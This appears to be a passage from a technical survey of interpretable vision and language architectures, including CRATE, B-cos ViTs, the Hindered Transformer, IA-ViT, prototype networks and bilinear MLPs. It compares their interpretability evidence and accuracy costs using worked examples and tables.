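CRATE's derivation explains what a layer is for, but not what its learned parts represent. CRATE-B has 12 layers, each with a dictionary of 768 entries, for a total of 9,216. If entry 412 of layer 8 is active on a patch of a husky's ear, then according to the theory, the layer is building a sparse description of that patch. Researchers still have to find out by experiment whether the entry stands for fur, a pointed shape or several unrelated things, as they would with any MLP neuron.

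Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, ran such an experiment on text. They built CRATE language models with up to 12 layers and gave the ISTA block four times as many code entries as a token has numbers, to match the hidden layer of GPT-2's MLP block. They scored the entries with the kind of label test that Chiaburu and colleagues used on SAE features, but with text excerpts instead of images. The scores in the table appear to be correlations between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over entries and layers:

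| Layers | Top and random excerpts: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random excerpts only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Short excerpts: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every depth except one layer, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. Its advantage was largest on random excerpts, which suggests that its entries are less often active on unrelated text. With 12 layers, the difference on the other two tests almost disappeared. CRATE has fewer parameters than GPT-2 at equal depth, but this doesn't explain the result, since the 12-layer CRATE also beat a 6-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters. All the scores are low for both models, however. If they are correlations, the best average is only about 0.14,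 so the descriptions predict little of what the entries do.

In another test, Bai and Ma trained SAEs on both models. An SAE should add little if CRATE's code already separates features well. On short excerpts, the SAE raised CRATE's score by 34.8 points, almost as much as the 38.1 points it added for GPT-2. On the mixture of top and random excerpts, it lowered CRATE's score by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5. Bai and Ma conclude that CRATE's representations are closer to optimal, but the result for short excerpts suggests that these representations still leave many features unseparated.

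CRATE's code has one clear advantage over an SAE's. It is part of the model's own computation, so there is no reconstruction error that could contain missed features. Bai and Ma switched on individual entries by hand, and in their examples the model's word predictions changed in line with the entries' descriptions. However, CRATE is a weaker language model than GPT-2. In Yang, Li and colleagues' comparison, the validation loss was 3.37 for CRATE, 3.14 for a CRATE-α that had completed 55% of the planned training, and 2.85 for GPT-2.

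For images, the evidence that CRATE has meaningful parts comes mainly from its attention heads and patch tokens, as in the segmentation experiments. A comparable test would score CRATE's dictionary entries in the same way on photographs and compare them with the neurons of an equally accurate ViT.

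## Other architectures built to explain their own predictions

CRATE's design starts from an objective for the tokens. Other researchers start from the kind of explanation they want, such as how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, and constrain the network to provide it. Each of their designs makes part of the computation readable, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### B-cos ViTs: one matrix for each image

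A linear model y = Wx is easy to explain because each output is a sum to which input i contributes wᵢxᵢ. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) describes a ViT that keeps this property by making every part "dynamic linear", meaning that the part multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Attention already has nearly this form because it computes a weighted sum of values.

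Networks with ReLU are dynamic linear too, apart from their constants, but their contribution maps are very noisy. In such a network, a unit can produce a large output simply by having large weights. B-cos networks prevent this. Each unit scales its weight vector to length 1, giving ŵ, and computes

output = |cos(a, ŵ)|^(B−1) · (ŵ · a)

where a is the unit's input and B is a constant above 1. The output is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes them towards patterns that occur in the images.

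In the MLP block, Böhle and colleagues replaced both linear layers with B-cos layers and removed GELU and the normalisation. Each neuron consists of two units and passes on the larger output. Every part of the network now multiplies its input by some matrix, and a residual connection only adds the identity matrix I. The matrices therefore multiply into one:

y = W_class(x) · W_MLP,12(x) · W_att,12(x) · … · W_tokens(x) · x = W(x)x

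Take a network with two layers, B = 2 and the input x = (4, 3), which has length 5. The first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with x are 0.8 and 0.6, so they output 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (3.2, 1.8) is 3.36 and its cosine is 0.915, which gives an output of 3.075. Written as matrices,

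W₁(x) = [[0.8, 0], [0, 0.6]], W₂(x) = 0.915 · [0.6, 0.8]

W(x) = W₂(x)W₁(x) = [0.4393, 0.4393]

The two inputs contribute 0.4393 × 4 = 1.757 and 0.4393 × 3 = 1.318, which add up to exactly 3.075.

But these contributions can't be used to predict what happens when an input changes. Setting the second input to zero lowers the output by 1.635, to 1.44, rather than by the input's contribution of 1.318, because the cosines change too. The matrix also doesn't show why its entries are 0.4393. They depend on the cosines, and a B-cos unit detects a pattern by having a high cosine. W(x) contains the values of the cosines but not the reasons for them, much as DAVE's maps leave out what opened a neuron's gate. W(x) also includes the attention weights without the queries and keys that produced them.

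Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on 250 collages of four photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right photograph. The built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as attention rollout, the best of the other methods they applied to the same models. In a deletion test, the built-in maps scored about twice as high. The comparison did not include LRP on the B-cos ViTs because nobody had defined LRP rules for them.

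An ordinary transformer can also be written as an exact matrix for each image. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which expresses the whole transformer, including its MLP blocks and normalisation, as a single operator that depends on the input. For the tokens of ViT-B/16, this operator would have about 23 billion entries per photograph. B-cos adds alignment between weights and image patterns, which makes the rows of W(x) clear enough to display as coloured pictures. Each picture explains only one prediction, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which features the model relies on across a whole dataset.

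### The Hindered Transformer: one contribution per patch

In an ordinary ViT, a contribution from the token over a husky's ear may contain information from the snow beside it. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, removed the connections that cause this mixing. In their Hindered Transformer (HiT), patches never attend to each other, and the MLP blocks never process the class token. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

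class token ← class token + MSA(class token, patches)

patch ← patch + MLP(patch)

In HiT, attention only adds weighted vectors from the patches, so the final class token is a sum with one term per patch and layer. Applying the linear classifier to each term gives that patch's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class score. The constants and the class token's starting vector don't come from any patch, so HiT divides them equally among the patches.

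The sum doesn't completely separate the patches' contributions. A patch's value vector depends only on that patch, but its attention weight also depends on the other patches' scores. If two patches have scores of 2 and 0 before the softmax, the first receives a weight of 0.88. If something in the second patch raises its score to 2, the first patch's weight falls to 0.5, even though its pixels haven't changed. After the first layer, the class token that supplies the query also contains information from the whole image. The snow can therefore change the contribution mapped to the ear, and the map won't show that the snow caused the change.

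On ImageNet, HiT's own maps had an insertion score of 0.57 when the test started from a black image, compared with 0.49 for GradCAM, a gradient method, and 0.40 for a form of rollout applied to the same network. In 93.4% of a set of bird photographs, the centre of the map lay inside the bird's bounding box. Like other attribution maps, HiT's maps don't show which features the network used.

Patches need to exchange information for high accuracy. The Base model reached 71.5% on ImageNet when patches stayed entirely separate, and 75.0% when the network averaged 2 by 2 blocks of neighbouring tokens at some layers. Averaging blurs the map, because HiT has to divide each contribution equally among the four tokens. In another version of the network, replacing the averaging with a learned 3 by 3 convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but also mixed the patches in ways that the map can't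 separate.

### IA-ViT: an interpreter trained with the predictor

Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*, left the 12 layers of ViT-B/16 unchanged and added a second output. The usual predictor classifies the image from the class token. An "interpreter" classifies it from the patch tokens, using one attention head and a small classifier, and the head's attention weights serve as the explanation. The training loss is

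L = β · L_ce + (1 − β)(L_kd + L_reg)

L_ce penalises wrong predictions. L_kd penalises the interpreter when its class probabilities differ from the predictor's. L_reg compares the interpreter's attention with the class token's attention in the last ViT layer, averaged over heads.

On CIFAR-10, the predictor and interpreter were similarly accurate, at 97.51% and 97.24%, while an ordinary ViT reached 98.93%. Mondal and Jagtap accept IA-ViT as an architectural answer to the weaknesses of attribution after training. But matching outputs are weak evidence of faithfulness, as with ProPublica's model of COMPAS. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations whose outputs match the model's from those whose intermediate steps also match, and L_kd rewards only matching outputs.

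An experiment by Qiang and colleagues shows that the predictor and interpreter can agree more closely while the maps get worse. When they trained the model to tell dogs from cats without L_reg, the predictor and interpreter reached almost identical accuracies of 99.60% and 99.62%, compared with 98.82% and 97.76% with L_reg. But removing L_reg raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.62 to 0.73, and lowered the insertion score, where higher is better, from 0.88 to 0.84.

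L_reg is also a weak constraint because it compares the distributions of attention maps over a batch of images, not the predictor's and interpreter's maps for each image. If the predictor attends to the left of one photograph and the right of another, and the interpreter does the reverse, the two sets of maps can be the same and the penalty zero. Even a perfect match for every image would only reproduce last-layer attention, which is an unreliable guide to what caused a prediction.

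Qiang and colleagues found that IA-ViT's maps scored better than most of the attribution methods they tested, but they applied those methods to an ordinary ViT, so the scores partly reflect differences between the two networks. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion curves from different models aren't directly comparable if the models differ in confidence.

### Prototype ViTs: comparison with learned examples

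Prototype networks use examples to explain their predictions. ProtoPNet, a convolutional network, calculates class scores from the distances between its vectors for patches of an image and a set of learned prototypes. Researchers can display each prototype as part of an image, so an explanation might show that a bird's wing is close to a prototype of a blue jay's wing.

ProtoPFormer brings this approach to ViTs by comparing both the class token and the patch tokens with prototypes. According to figures that Jeanneret and colleagues collected, its Small version reached 84.9% accuracy on a dataset of bird species, 90.0% on dog breeds and 90.9% on cars. DeiT-S, an ordinary ViT of the same size class, reached 83.0%, 89.6% and 92.4%. The prototypes appear to reduce accuracy little or not at all on such tasks, although the figures come from different training runs.

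A well-known objection is that the network and a person may judge similarity differently. Someone who sees the two wings side by side will probably assume that the network matched their shape or markings, but their vectors might be close because both wings are blue, slightly blurred or set against leaves. To find out, researchers would have to change one property at a time, such as the colour of one wing, and measure how much the distance between the vectors changes.

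Using a ViT adds another problem, which Jeanneret and colleagues note in ProtoPFormer. Its patch tokens don't contain purely local information, so a token over a bird's wing could match a prototype because of the bird's head. ProtoPFormer also uses attention rollout to decide which tokens to keep. The final comparison is easy to follow, but ordinary attention and MLP blocks produce the vectors it compares.

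### Bilinear MLPs: weights that can be read directly

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the MLP block itself. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP has two weight vectors, w and v, and its activation is the product of two dot products:

a = (w · x)(v · x)

There is no GELU or ReLU, because the multiplication provides the nonlinearity. An output matrix then combines the neurons as usual. To find out what pushes the output in some direction, such as the score for the digit 5, let uⱼ be the amount that neuron j adds in that direction per unit of activation. The total is

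u₁(w₁ · x)(v₁ · x) + u₂(w₂ · x)(v₂ · x) + … = xᵀQx

The matrix Q follows from the weights alone and is the same for every input. Its entry in row i and column j shows how strongly inputs i and j act together. Because xᵀQx gives entry (i, j) and entry (j, i) the same role, one can replace both by their average, which makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1 and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

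xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

For example, suppose a single neuron computes x₁x₂, where x₁ is the strength of "fur" and x₂ is the strength of "snow". It responds only if both are present. Q is [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], and its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. For x = (2, 1), the two terms are 2.25 and −0.25, which add up to x₁x₂ = 2. For fur alone, x = (2, 0), the terms are 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

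A GELU neuron can also respond to a combination of fur and snow, but one has to try many inputs to see how the two interact. In a bilinear block, the interaction is an entry in a matrix. Dividing the output of 2 between fur and snow still requires a convention, but Q shows that the effect is entirely joint. Because of the square, an eigenvector responds equally strongly to a pattern and to its exact negative, which makes it harder to interpret.

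Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They calculated the eigenvectors for each class and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. For trousers, one detected the gap between the legs. Most of the 512 eigenvalues were negligible, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by 0.01%.

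The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used these eigenvectors to construct, without running the network, patterns of edge pixels that made it misclassify digits.

In one experiment, a network had to report whether a digit resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. This is stronger evidence than plausible strokes because the researchers could check the result against the known rule used to label the images.

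### From one bilinear layer to deep image networks

In a deeper network, researchers have to choose which output directions to explain, since only the last layer connects directly to the classes. For bilinear language models, Pearce and colleagues used SAE features, so the method again depends on a dataset and a learned dictionary. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the activations with a correlation above 0.75, measured where the feature was active. But the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, and each one isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

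In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked bilinear layers and analysed them together. Their χ-net can be rewritten as one large multilinear map, which an algorithm called ODT reduces to its most important directions. They trained a three-layer version on greyscale photographs of house numbers and found that they could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The interactions in the first two layers were almost entirely linear, so they could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where the eigenvectors looked like digits.

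This shortcut may not exist for harder images. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so three layers can reach degree 8 and twelve can reach 4,096. Dooms and colleagues expect the interactions in deeper models to be harder to interpret. The χ-net also has no attention, and the softmax in standard attention can't be written as a multilinear map.

Large image models can work without GELU. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) trained networks called PolyNeXt, whose MLP blocks multiply two linear projections, as Pearce and colleagues' blocks do, but normalise the product. Their Base model with attention, which has 41 million parameters, also replaces the softmax's exponential with a fourth power. It reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for a similar model with ordinary activation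 functions. In the smallest models, putting GELU back into the MLP blocks lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

PolyNeXt uses convolutions in its first two stages and can have almost 200 layers, so it is not a plain ViT. Wang and colleagues built it partly to make computing on encrypted data easier, and they tested its accuracy and robustness but did not study what its weights mean. No published study appears to have applied the eigenvector analysis to a ViT trained on ImageNet.

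Converting an existing ViT would also be difficult. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it further, which raised its loss by about 0.05. But TinyLlama's MLP blocks already multiplied two signals, unlike those of ViT-B/16, where the same procedure would reduce each block to a single linear map. Converting ViT-B/16 would therefore require adding a second set of input weights to each block and training them.

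### What happens to the MLP block, and what it costs

The designs differ in how much of the MLP block they make interpretable. The accuracies below come from different datasets and training procedures, so each is best compared with the ordinary model in the same row.

| Model | Change to the MLP block | Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos-B | Cosine factors replace GELU | ImageNet | 74.4% | 81.1% |
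| HiT-B | Processes patches only, without mixing by attention | ImageNet | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| IA-ViT | None | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| ProtoPFormer-S | None | Bird species | 84.9% | 83.0% |
| χ-net, three layers | Products replace ReLU | House numbers | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| PolyNeXt-B with attention | Products replace the activation function | ImageNet | 84.9% | 84.5% |

How much accuracy B-cos ViTs lose depends on which ordinary ViTs they are compared with. Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos and ordinary ViTs by the same simple procedure, on top of convolutional networks with equal accuracy, and the B-cos versions did at least as well in almost every configuration. The table's figures come from Jeanneret and colleagues, who compare B-cos-B with DeiT-B, which has a stronger training recipe, so training may account for part of the gap. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs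 and Vision Transformers* (2023), a longer training procedure raised the accuracy of a convolutional B-cos network by 3.2 points to 80.2%.

B-cos lets researchers trace an MLP neuron's effect through later layers, but only by tallying contributions for one image at a time. HiT simplifies the neuron's input. In a version without averaging, a neuron in layer 8 depends only on the 768 colour values of one patch and the patch's position, whereas in ViT-B/16 it can depend on the whole photograph. Researchers could therefore study the neuron by running single patches through the network. However, a stack of ordinary MLP blocks still turns those 768 values into an activation, and its neurons may be as polysemantic as any others.

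Only the bilinear designs make the interactions inside the block readable from its weights, for all inputs at once. Someone would still have to find out what a token's coordinates represent, perhaps with an SAE. Gauderis and colleagues propose to automate part of this work by rewriting a trained network into simpler parts that compute the same function, aiming for a shorter description of the network. It is not known whether the parts of a rewritten ViT would match anything a person recognises in a photograph.
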